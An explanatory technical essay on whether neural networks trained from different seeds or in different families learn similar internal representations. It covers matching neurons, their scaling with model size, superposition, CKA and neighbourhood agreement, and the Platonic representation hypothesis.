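In GPT-2 Small, only about one neuron in twenty has a close counterpart in copies of the model trained from other seeds. A larger model could have more matching neurons in total and still have a smaller share of neurons that match. Gurnee and colleagues measured this share in three language models, comparing one copy of each with four others that differed only in their seeds. A neuron counted as matching if its excess correlation was above 0.5:

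| Model | MLP layers × neurons per layer | Neurons | Matching share | Matching neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 × 3,072 | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 × 3,072 | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 × 4,096 | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,253 |

(The count for GPT-2 Medium works out at 1.27%, slightly more than the percentage in the paper.)

### Why three models don't make a trend

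Results from the two GPT-2 models suggest that the share of matching neurons falls as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues consider this explanation and mention earlier work that found good verbal descriptions for a smaller share of neurons in larger models. But Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 Small and less than a third of its matching share, so something other than size can have an effect this large. These two models differ in their training text, in how they encode word positions, and in dropout, which only GPT-2 Small used.

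The three numbers are weak evidence of how the number of matches changes with model size, because the trend depends on which two models one compares. In a power-law fit, the number of matches is proportional to N^α for a model with N neurons. The exponent α is about −0.2 from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, so the number of matches falls, but it is about 1 from Pythia-160M to GPT-2 Medium, so the number grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues leave the effect of scale open until someone trains larger models from several seeds.

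Near-duplicate neurons may also explain part of GPT-2 Small's lead. In these models, several neurons often respond to almost the same thing, such as one particular word, and excess correlation counts each one. Neurons within GPT-2 Small have more similar weights than neurons within either of the other two models.

Larger models also offer more random mixtures to choose from, which could raise the baseline and lower the count of matching neurons. For example, a neuron with a best correlation of 0.85 counts as matching if the best random mixture reaches 0.30, but not if it reaches 0.40. A higher baseline doesn't seem to be the main cause here, though, because the baselines of Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium have almost identical distributions.

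### Mutual matches in models with up to 30 billion parameters

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the count to much larger models. They trained none of these models themselves. Instead, they took existing models from different families and paired them at roughly equal sizes. For each pair, they did the following:

1. They ran both models on the same inputs, which were about 10 million tokens of text or 50,000 images.
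2. They lined up the activity. Two language models may split a text into tokens differently, so they cut it only where both models have a boundary and averaged each neuron's activity within each piece. For images, they resampled the activity to a common grid.
3. They computed the correlation between every MLP neuron of one model and every MLP neuron of the other.
4. They kept a pair of neurons only if each was the other's best match.

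They call these neurons Rosetta Neurons, a name from a 2023 study of image models.

This rule and excess correlation can give very different percentages for the same two models, so percentages from the two methods can't be compared. Suppose one model has four neurons that respond to commas and the other has three. All seven could have an excess correlation above 0.5, but at most three pairs can be mutual best matches, and there may be only one. On the other hand, the mutual rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons with a correlation of 0.3 count as a match if neither correlates more strongly with any other neuron in the opposite model.

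The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. The smallest pair was Pythia-160M and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and the largest was OPT-30B and Qwen2.5-32B. The vision models had about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Each vision pair consisted of a diffusion model and a model that analyses images, and the diffusion model generated the test images.

In both domains, the number of matches followed

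matches = c · N^α

where N is the average number of neurons in the two models and c depends on the families. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because it is below 1, the number of matches grows with size while their share of all neurons shrinks.

The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With α = 0.6, the number of matches grows by a factor of 50^0.6, or about 10.5. Their share changes by a factor of 50^(−0.4), or about 0.21:

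| Exponent | Growth in matches | Share of neurons, relative to the smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 times | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 10.5 times | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 0.31 |

If 4,000 neurons (10%) matched in the smallest model, for example, the largest model would have about 42,000 matches at α = 0.6, or 2.1% of its neurons. The number of neurons without a match would rise from 36,000 to nearly 2 million.

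The exponent did not depend much on the details of the method. When Dravid and colleagues loosened the rule so that each neuron only had to be among the other's top few matches, they found more pairs, but the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1. Growth was also sublinear when they counted only neurons that matched across three families. In a test with two image-analysis models, generated images yielded about 93% as many matches as real ones, and the two sets of matches overlapped substantially.

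The fits look good, with an R² of about 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points, and a straight line on a logarithmic graph often fits three points well. In vision, the longer curves also combine different families of diffusion model. The three smallest sizes come from one family and the two largest from two others, so some of the apparent effect of size could be due to family.

The number of matching neurons rose steadily with model size in the DINOv2 family of vision models, but not in its successor, DINOv3. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps some statistics of the intermediate layers close to their values from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how the neurons organize features. If so, the growth in matches depends on training as well as model size.

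### Matches that could arise by chance

In larger models, each neuron has more candidates to match with, so the number of matches might grow even if the models had learned nothing in common. Dravid and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they matched untrained networks with random weights and found few matches and no systematic growth with size. Then they matched trained models after shuffling the inputs to one of them, and found only about 20 to 100 matches, again with no steady trend.

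These results are reassuring because mutual matching can produce many matches by chance. If the correlations between two models with N neurons each were independent random numbers, each entry in the N-by-N table would have a probability of 1/(2N − 1) of being the highest in both its row and its column, so about half of all neurons would have a mutual match. The real number was probably so much lower because the activations of many neurons in a model rise and fall together, which lets a few neurons be the best match for many others.

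Neither check tests whether the two models share individual axes. If their neurons pointed in uniformly random directions within a shared subspace, about half of them would again have a mutual match, and these matches would disappear when the inputs were shuffled. But the number of matches would grow in proportion to N, so exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 are evidence against uniformly random directions. A more direct test would be to randomly mix one model's neurons and repeat the matching, as in the baseline for excess correlation.

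### A limited budget for clean neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model of superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than neurons. A neuron dominated by one feature is easy to match across models, while a neuron that mixes many features may have no counterpart.

Let s_r measure how cleanly feature r appears in its best neuron:

s_r = (variance from feature r) / (variance from other features + σ²)

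where σ² is a small amount of noise that never goes away. If a feature has the same s in two models and everything else in the two neurons is unrelated, the correlation between the neurons is s/(1 + s). This is 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.9 for s = 9.

The next step is to work out how a network should divide its neurons among the features. The features are ranked by importance, meaning how much each one helps to reduce the loss, and the importance of feature r falls off as

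w_r ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1

Isolating a feature more cleanly has diminishing returns. Reading the neuron reduces the variance of one's uncertainty about the feature from 1 to 1/(1 + s_r), so the benefit is proportional to w_r log(1 + s_r). Raising s_r from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, but raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09.

The network also has a limited budget. Because of the noise, s_r can't exceed the feature's variance in its neuron divided by σ². The total variance of the activity is at most proportional to the number of neurons, so

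Σ_r s_r ≤ κN

for some constant κ. The best division gives the same marginal benefit, w_r/(1 + s_r), to every feature that receives any of the budget. Otherwise the network could gain by moving some of the budget from one feature to another. This leads to

1 + s_r = (r_0/r)^β for r < r_0

and s_r = 0 for all less important features. The cutoff r_0 is the rank at which the budget runs out. Adding up s_r over all features up to the cutoff gives approximately r_0^β/(β − 1) when r_0 is large. Setting this equal to κN shows that

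r_0 ∝ N^(1/β)

Finally, suppose a feature produces a match if s_r is at least some threshold τ. The last feature to do so has rank r_0/(1 + τ)^(1/β), a fixed fraction of r_0. The number of matches is therefore also proportional to N^(1/β), which grows more slowly than N because β is above 1.

An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β = 1.67, and the observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β from 2.0 down to about 1.4. When a network has more neurons, part of the added capacity goes to new features and the rest makes important features even cleaner. In the formula, 1 + s_r for any given feature grows in proportion to N. A feature with s = 1 in a network of 40,000 neurons would have s = 99 in a network of 2 million, and the correlation between its neurons in two networks of the same size would rise from 0.50 to 0.99.

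This is also the least realistic part of the explanation. A neuron can become cleaner without limit only if its variance also grows without limit. With β = 1.67, the most important feature would take up nearly half of the budget at any network size. If s had a fixed maximum for every neuron, the budget would spread over more features, and the number of matches would grow in proportion to N. The sublinear exponent therefore depends on the assumption that the limit applies only to the average variance per neuron, not to each neuron's variance.

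Dravid and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks with up to 131,072 neurons, and mutual matching recovered exponents close to 1/β. But they built the simulated activity from the values of s_r that the formula predicts. The simulation therefore shows that their matching method can detect such a pattern, but it doesn't test whether training produces it. They say a derivation from the training process is still missing.

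### Selective neurons and a mixed background

The model also predicts that, as networks grow, matching neurons will become more selective for single features, while the others will continue to respond to mixtures of features. Dravid and colleagues call this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

In language models, selectivity was measured by comparing each neuron's outgoing weights with the direction that represents each token in the vocabulary, then calculating the excess kurtosis of these similarities. The kurtosis is high if a few tokens stand out from the rest. As model size increased, its average rose among matching neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, but stayed near zero among non-matching neurons. For vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether a single visual feature explained the 20 images that activated a neuron most. In larger models, it found such a feature more often for matching neurons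 and less often for the rest.

GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge. In a separate test, it was 79% accurate at predicting which of ten new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50% for guessing. What counts as "one feature" also depends on the definition, since a neuron that responds to cats and dogs is selective for mammals but not for a species.

The rise in selectivity among matching neurons could partly come from selection. Suppose selectivity has the same bell-shaped distribution at every model size, and the most selective neurons are the ones that match. As the share of neurons that match falls, the average selectivity of the matching neurons would then rise even if no neuron became more selective. For example, the top 10% of neurons would average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 2% would average 2.4. But selection alone can't explain the whole pattern, because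 it would also slightly raise the average selectivity of the remaining neurons, whereas the vision results show a decline.

Larger models also have matching neurons for more specialized content. In larger Pythia models, a greater share of the texts that activated these neurons most strongly came from code and mathematics. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the larger ones had not seen more code. This fits the idea that a network represents less important features cleanly enough to match only when it has many neurons.

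One matching neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activity to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 0.98 out of 1. A non-matching neuron from the same layer, whose strongest activations also seemed to involve JavaScript, scored 0.09, barely better than random selection. This comparison covers only one neuron of each kind, chosen as an illustration.

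Comparisons between seeds support the link between selectivity and matching, but not the claim that it grows with model size. The matching neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to one specific thing. Many respond to a particular word, a grammatical form such as negation, or a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, GPT-2 Medium has a matching neuron that responds mainly to that letter. The inputs to the other neurons typically follow a bell curve, as a sum of many unrelated signals would.

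*Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports a similar link between models of different designs. In all twelve comparisons among four vision models, more selective neurons tended to have closer matches in the other model. The relationship was weaker among three language models.

### Different families instead of different seeds

The main limit of the scaling result is that no pair consists of two runs of the same model. OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B differ in their training data, design and training method as well as their seeds. Neurons that match despite these differences are probably robust, and two runs of one model might well share many more. But the exponent for repeated runs could differ. If the training data of two families overlap mostly in common topics, for example, a feature for a rare topic might appear clearly in both runs of one family but be absent from the other. The number of matches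 would then grow more slowly with model size between families than between seeds.

The results don't separate the effect of width from that of depth either. Shi and colleagues note that width and depth both grow with size in the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families, and GPT-2 Medium is both deeper and wider than GPT-2 Small. Matching neurons occur throughout the models, but Dravid and colleagues found no pattern across layers that held at every size.

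The seed comparison by Gurnee and colleagues doesn't fit the power law well. With an exponent of 0.6, GPT-2 Medium should have about 80% more matches than GPT-2 Small, but it had about 18% fewer. This is weak evidence against the law because the comparison used a different criterion and GPT-2 Small seems unusual. The PolyPythia models would allow a better test because they include ten seeds at each size. Applying both criteria to the same runs would show whether the exponent stays below 1 when only the seed varies.

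Having more matching neurons also doesn't mean that larger models are more alike overall. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored 162 models on how universal their representations are. The scores barely correlated with the number of parameters (0.08) and had no reliable relationship with accuracy.

### Shared features among the unmatched neurons

The share of matching neurons can shrink as models grow even if larger models have no less in common. In the superposition model of Dravid and colleagues, both networks have the same features, ranked in the same order, at every size. The matching share still falls towards zero, because a growing majority of neurons mix these features in ways that differ between networks.

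Subspace agreement need not fall when fewer neurons match. If a network has four equally important features per neuron, packed at random, the formula Liu and colleagues derived gives a linear CKA of about 0.2, whatever the network's size.

Longon and colleagues prove that the neurons left unmatched in real networks could all be different mixtures of shared features. If two networks mix the same features, only a few features are active at a time, and the mixtures meet certain technical conditions, an exact method can recover the features from each network separately. The matching score between the recovered features is then 1, however badly the original neurons matched. Real sparse autoencoders recover features only approximately, and they raised the matching scores of image networks trained from different seeds in some layers but not in others.

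Longon and colleagues also tried to predict the neurons of one image network from another trained from a different seed, using weighted sums of either the other network's neurons or its autoencoder's entries. The entries generally gave better predictions, as one would expect if the networks mix the same features differently. When there are more features than neurons, weighted sums of neurons can't separate them all, but an autoencoder can use the fact that few are active at once. A weighted sum of the separated features can then reproduce the mixtures in the network being predicted.

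However, replacing the neurons of *both* networks with autoencoder entries gave worse predictions than using plain neurons in every case except the 32-unit toy networks. The researchers attribute this to the errors of the two autoencoders adding up.

An autoencoder's features can depend on its own seed, which makes it hard to put a number on the shared part. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained autoencoders of three sizes from a second seed and counted how many features matched:

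| Features in the autoencoder | Matching features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

As with neurons, the number of matching features grows with autoencoder size while the share falls. Large networks probably need large autoencoders, and at the largest size here almost half of the features had no counterpart after retraining. Any comparison between two networks would therefore need a control in which both autoencoders are trained on the same network. If 55% of features matched in that control and 50% matched between networks, most of the unmatched features would be due to the instability of the autoencoders rather than a difference between the networks.

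## Whether frontier models should be expected to converge more strongly

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and most of them are very large. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the internal activity of two frontier models that differ only in their random seeds. Expectations about how similar two such models would be are therefore based on studies of much smaller networks, or on comparisons between models that also differ in data and design.

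### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows. Under this hypothesis, models' representations should become more alike as the models grow and learn from more data and tasks, because they come to reflect the same underlying world.

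Part of the evidence comes from 78 vision models compared by Huh and colleagues. They counted how many of 19 image classification tasks each model could solve, and measured neighbourhood agreement (k = 10) between models on 1,000 photographs. Models that solved many tasks agreed with each other more than weak models did. However, 60 of the 78 were ResNets trained on dozens of different image collections, many of them synthetic. If most of the weak models were among these ResNets, they may have disagreed partly because they were trained on such different images.

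Huh and colleagues' other main result is that language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, as measured on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. But the highest agreement was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They found only a very weak trend when they used CKA, even between models of the same modality.

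Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is task generality. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, an idea close to the contravariance principle. The second is capacity. If there is a best representation, a large model is more likely to express something close to it, while two small models may fall short in different ways. Capacity could also make models less similar, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. The third cause, a bias of deep networks towards simple solutions, would counteract this, and Huh and colleagues suppose that the bias gets stronger with size.

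They also work out what models might converge on in an idealized world. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two observations, x_a and x_b, occurred close together or come from random moments. The best representation f for this task satisfies

f(x_a) · f(x_b) = log [ P(x_a | x_b) / P(x_a) ] + c

where P(x_a) is how often x_a occurs, P(x_a | x_b) is how often it occurs near x_b, and c is a constant. The dot product is high if the two observations occur together more often than chance would suggest. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that either is enough to identify the event. Images and sentences then occur together in the same pattern, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same table of dot products.

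Real images and sentences don't correspond so exactly. Huh and colleagues mention that a picture can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech. But even in the idealized world, the result covers only some kinds of agreement. Two networks with the same table of dot products have a CKA of 1 and identical neighbours, but their individual units need not match, because rotating f leaves every dot product unchanged.

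### From small networks to two runs of a frontier model

Two runs of one model have the same design, data and objective, so they seem to have even more reason to agree than models from different developers do. Together with the experiments on smaller networks, this suggests the following argument:

1. Greater width, generalization, shared data and longer training make networks from different seeds more similar.
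2. Frontier models have more of each than the networks in those experiments.
3. The effects continue at larger sizes and add up.
4. The similarity scores measure structure that the networks have learned in common.

If all of this is true, two runs of a frontier model should be more alike inside than two runs of a small one.

The evidence that these conditions raise similarity is strongest for the effect of width on subspace similarity. But very wide ResNets trained on small datasets developed dominant directions that differed between seeds. Language models plausibly avoid this problem because they train on far more varied data. The evidence is much weaker for longer training, which raised unit agreement only slightly in language models and had conflicting effects on subspace similarity.

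### Width relative to the task and the data

Frontier models are wide, and GPT-3 was already well past the width of about 4,000 at which the language networks of Vyas and colleagues came close to their infinite-width limit. But those networks trained on a single pass over roughly 100 million words. A network that has to learn much more may need to be much wider before versions trained from different seeds agree equally well.

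Width may not increase relative to data as models grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a standard rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed computing budget: increase training tokens in proportion to parameters. At a fixed depth, a network ten times as wide has about 100 times as many parameters, so under this rule it would train on about 100 times as many tokens, or about ten times as many per unit of width.

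Larger models also keep achieving lower losses, so the smaller ones can't have reached the point where extra width makes no difference. If models grow but the number of features per unit stays constant, random packing would keep CKA from rising.

The other conditions don't simply increase with size either. Two seeds of the same model share all their training text whether the model is large or small, so shared data can't explain why large pairs would agree more. Small language models already generalize, so increasing their size isn't comparable to switching from random labels to true ones. Frontier models train on more tokens in total, but not necessarily more per parameter. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained character-level models, the disagreement between seeds changed little beyond 25 bytes of text per parameter.

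Extra parameters can also fail to increase convergence when they are added outside the image encoder. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared vision models' representations of the same galaxies in images from two telescopes. Three versions of PaliGemma 2, a model for images and text, had 3, 10 and 28 billion parameters but equally large image encoders. Their neighbourhood agreement between telescopes was 11.5%, 12.2% and 7.0%, respectively. The largest version also retained less information about the galaxies' physical properties than the other two.

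### How fast disagreement shrinks

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the effect of size continues, although it concerns outputs only. They took several runs of a model, averaged their log probabilities for the next token, and rescaled the result so that the probabilities added up to 1. They then calculated

spread = average loss of the single runs − loss of the averaged prediction

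The spread is 0 if all runs make the same predictions. In three public families of language models with separate seeds, it followed

spread ∝ N^(−γ)

where N is the number of parameters and γ was between about 0.14 and 0.20. Disagreement therefore keeps shrinking with size, as the argument requires, but slowly. With ten times as many parameters, 63% to 72% of it remains.

This is much slower than in the theory of very wide networks, where the variance between seeds falls in proportion to 1/width. When predictions are similar, their spread behaves like a variance, so a hundredfold increase in parameters at fixed depth, which makes a network ten times wider, should leave only 10% of the spread. The measured exponents imply that 40% to 52% remains. Real models also get deeper as they grow, which may explain part of the difference, since variation between seeds can build up across layers. Ravanbakhsh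 and colleagues point to difficult tokens, which account for a growing share of the total disagreement because it shrinks more slowly on them.

As models get larger, their error above the unavoidable minimum shrinks faster than the disagreement between runs. In one family, DataDecide models trained on web text, this error fell with an exponent of 0.253 and the disagreement with an exponent of 0.162. A model ten times as large would therefore have 56% of the original error and 69% of the original disagreement. So a growing share of the error is specific to the run, and averaging several runs can remove it. Any estimate of how fast this share grows depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss, which nobody knows exactly.

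The effects of different conditions also seem unlikely to add together. In image networks, the effects of changing the seed and changing the training images didn't seem to, and the effects of width, accuracy and more data could overlap in the same way. If width and more data help mainly by making networks more accurate, having all three may be little better than having one.

### The largest repeated runs

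Researchers do not seem to have compared internal activity across seeds in any language models larger than the 410-million-parameter Pythia models from *PolyPythias*. GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters. These Pythia models are also only 1,024 wide, a quarter of the width that the networks of Vyas and colleagues needed on a much smaller body of text.

Larger repeated runs exist, but the published comparisons don't look inside them:

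| Models | Parameters | Seeds | What researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | up to 410 million | 10 | internal activity and predictions |
| DataDecide | up to 1.28 billion | 3 | predictions |
| Marin | 3 billion | 3 | benchmark scores |

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports the Marin runs. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the data order, and the average benchmark scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Scores this close are weak evidence of internal similarity, since Yang and Park's transformers had almost equal losses but importantly different hidden layers.

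*Logic Before Language* (2026) comes closer to comparing models internally. For each of three seeds, it measures the CKA between every pair of layers within the model. The resulting charts are almost the same for all seeds, with an average correlation above 0.99. But each chart compares a model only with itself, so two runs could change by the same amount from layer to layer and still represent the inputs quite differently.

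Training a frontier model several times just to compare the runs would be very expensive. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to estimate the disagreement in outputs, which is to branch a single run partway through training and continue each branch with a different data order. In their character-level models, the share of disagreement lost by branching was about

0.857 (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the share of training that the branches have in common. Branches that split halfway lose about 63% of the disagreement between fully separate runs. If this rule also held for frontier models, a developer could measure the disagreement between two branches and calculate what a new seed would have produced. The rule comes from much smaller models, though, and similar branching experiments on hidden layers would be needed before using it for internal similarity.

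### Learned structure or a high baseline

Correcting for chance removed most of the trend in global similarity scores between vision and language models. But even a corrected score may not come from learning, because two untrained networks given the same inputs are also somewhat similar.

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), language models trained on simple children's stories from different seeds had an average CKA of 0.899, while two networks with random weights had 0.674. The random networks spread their activity over more directions, which raises the score expected by chance. If these are ordinary CKA scores on the 243 test sentences, chance alone would give about 0.3 for the random networks and at most 0.11 for the trained ones. Correcting for this leaves roughly 0.5 for the random networks and 0.9 for the trained ones. Training therefore adds more similarity than the raw scores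 suggest, but untrained networks still reach about half of the maximum score. A study of larger models would need untrained networks of each size for comparison, because random layers also become more alike as they get wider.

Borrell and colleagues tested more directly whether agreement reflects something the models have learned. For 21 pairs of vision models, they found the directions that best predicted a galaxy's distance, mass and rate of star formation, and removed them from both models. CKA fell by 21% on average and neighbourhood agreement by 7%. Removing the same number of random directions left CKA unchanged and slightly raised neighbourhood agreement. This is good evidence that physical information contributes to the similarity. But the control is rather weak, because a few random directions usually carry little of a layer's variance, and removing them would hardly change CKA anyway.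 A better test would be to remove directions that are unrelated to these physical properties but carry as much variance as the predictive ones.

The trend in neighbourhood agreement also depends on the test inputs. Koepke and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models when neighbours came from 1,024 items, but this trend was much weaker with a million items. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) partly defends the trend, reporting that agreement tracks performance again if the captions are clean and informative enough. Poor captions could hide a real trend, since a language model can't represent what its caption leaves out. But then the score depends on both the models and the test data, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also points out.

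### Broad layout and small neighbourhoods

Most of this debate is about vision and language models. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, instead compared 16 language models with each other, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They averaged each model's activity over the words of a sentence and measured the distances between sentences in the second-to-last layer. Then they ranked all the distances within each model and calculated

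score = Σ W_ij u_ij v_ij / √( Σ W_ij u_ij² · Σ W_ij v_ij² )

where u_ij and v_ij are the ranks of the distance between sentences i and j in the two models, each minus its weighted average. W_ij determines how much a pair of sentences counts. If all pairs count equally, this is ordinary representational similarity analysis (RSA). To focus on small neighbourhoods, Wu and Khosla set W_ij to 1 only if one sentence was among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models, and to 0 otherwise.

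On two collections of 10,000 sentences from the web, they found roughly the following averages:

| Nearest neighbours per sentence | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 |
| all sentences | 0.53 |

The models thus agreed fairly well on the broad layout of the sentences, but much less on the distances between similar ones.

The method of choosing pairs probably exaggerates this contrast. If two models have nothing in common, a pair of sentences that is close in one model can be at any distance in the other. Choosing pairs that are close in *either* model then creates a negative correlation, of about −0.6 for very small neighbourhoods, so a score of 0.10 is further above chance than it looks. Wu and Khosla found the same pattern when they used smoothly decreasing weights that multiply one factor from each model, which avoids this bias. Noise may explain some of the remaining gap,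 because distances between nearby sentences vary less and the same amount of noise then lowers a correlation more. The models probably do agree less at short range, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Wu and Khosla also tested which properties of sentences the agreement depends on. Among sentences with the same meaning, RSA was 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 for a varied set, but among sentences with the same grammatical form it was only 0.33. They also changed the sentences for one of the two models. Paraphrasing them lowered agreement only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. Changing whether a sentence was negated, as in "nobody is riding" and "a person is riding", lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18, but swapping who did what to whom barely changed it. Agreement was still 0.31 when both models received lists of made-up words, so much of what the models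 share doesn't depend on understanding a sentence the same way.

These results can be consistent with the finding of Gröger and colleagues that neighbourhood agreement keeps rising with capability while most of the global trend disappears, because local agreement can rise and still be low. Suppose two small models have a local score of 0.05 and two large ones 0.15, while both pairs have a global score of 0.53. Local agreement is three times as high in the large pair but still far below global agreement.

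The two studies also measured different things at short range. Gröger and colleagues counted shared neighbours, while Wu and Khosla compared the order of distances. Models can share neighbours without agreeing on distances, as You and colleagues emphasize. Wu and Khosla didn't test whether agreement grows with model size, and they leave open whether their results apply to substantially larger models.

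### Models that learned from the same teacher

DINOv3 is a family of vision models that shows how size can increase one kind of similarity and reduce another. Its largest model, with about 7 billion parameters, served as the teacher for smaller ones. They learned by distillation, which means that they were not independent but trained to imitate it. Borrell and colleagues measured each student's neighbourhood agreement with the teacher and with models from other families. On space telescope images of about 1,670 galaxies, they found:

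| Student's parameters | Agreement with the teacher | Average agreement with other families |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 27.8% | 23.0% |
| 86 million | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 37.4% | 18.0% |
| 840 million | 40.5% | 16.0% |

The larger students recovered the galaxies' physical properties at least about as well as the smaller ones, but were less similar to independently trained models. The pattern was similar for images from a ground-based telescope. In the other model families, neighbourhood agreement increased with size in 51 of 69 comparisons, compared with 9 of 27 for DINOv3.

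A supporter of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that it does not concern students of a single teacher. Perhaps a small student can reproduce only the general features of the teacher's representation, which most good models share, while a large student also picks up the teacher's peculiarities. The teacher agreed only 19.4% with other families, so imitating it closely would make a student less similar to them. This explanation is plausible, but it means that extra capacity brings a model closer to its training target, which need not be a common model of reality. Borrell and colleagues also caution that the DINOv3 models differ in other aspects of their training, so distillation may not be the only cause.

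Two large students of this teacher with different seeds would probably be very similar, since both would resemble the teacher. Similarity between models that differ only in seed could therefore rise with size even while similarity between model families falls.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose that, after rotating the representations into the best fit, the average representations of two families are a distance d apart, and that single runs scatter around their family's average with variance v. The expected squared distances are then

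- 2v between two runs from the same family
- d² + 2v between two runs from different families

If d² falls from 6 to 3 as models grow while v stays at 1, the squared distance between families falls from 8 to 5, and the squared distance between seeds stays at 2. A trend across families can therefore come entirely from their typical representations becoming more alike, even if the seed matters as much as before.

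Very strong agreement between families would still imply very strong agreement between seeds, because in this model runs from the same family can't be further apart than runs from different families. The agreement found so far is too low to tell us much about seeds this way.

### Predictions for larger models

The Platonic hypothesis makes no specific prediction about single units. If the power law that Dravid and colleagues found across model families also held across seeds, a model with 1,000 times as many neurons would have about 30 to 130 times as many matching neurons, but the fraction of its neurons that match would fall to about 3% to 13% of its original value.

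Subspace agreement should rise with model size, even after correcting for chance and for the similarity of untrained networks. If frontier models behave like very wide networks, CKA between seeds should approach 1, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/width. If they instead have a constant number of features per unit and pack them differently in each run, CKA should level off below 1. The five model sizes in PolyPythias could already show which prediction is more accurate, at least for small models.

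The argument also predicts that as models grow, two runs will share more of each input's nearest neighbours, even in very large collections of inputs. The evidence would be stronger if agreement also increased beyond the closest neighbour. For vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found more shared tree links than expected by chance after excluding nearest-neighbour links, but they did not establish a trend with model size.

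Outputs should continue to become more similar, though probably not identical. If the exponents that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured held from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, between 25% and 38% of the disagreement would remain. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that models trained on exactly the same data can leave recognizable traces in their text even when only the seed differs. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) attributes some preferences for particular tokens to the random starting weights and reports that these preferences remain detectable throughout training. Neither result rules out strong convergence, because detectable differences can still be very small.
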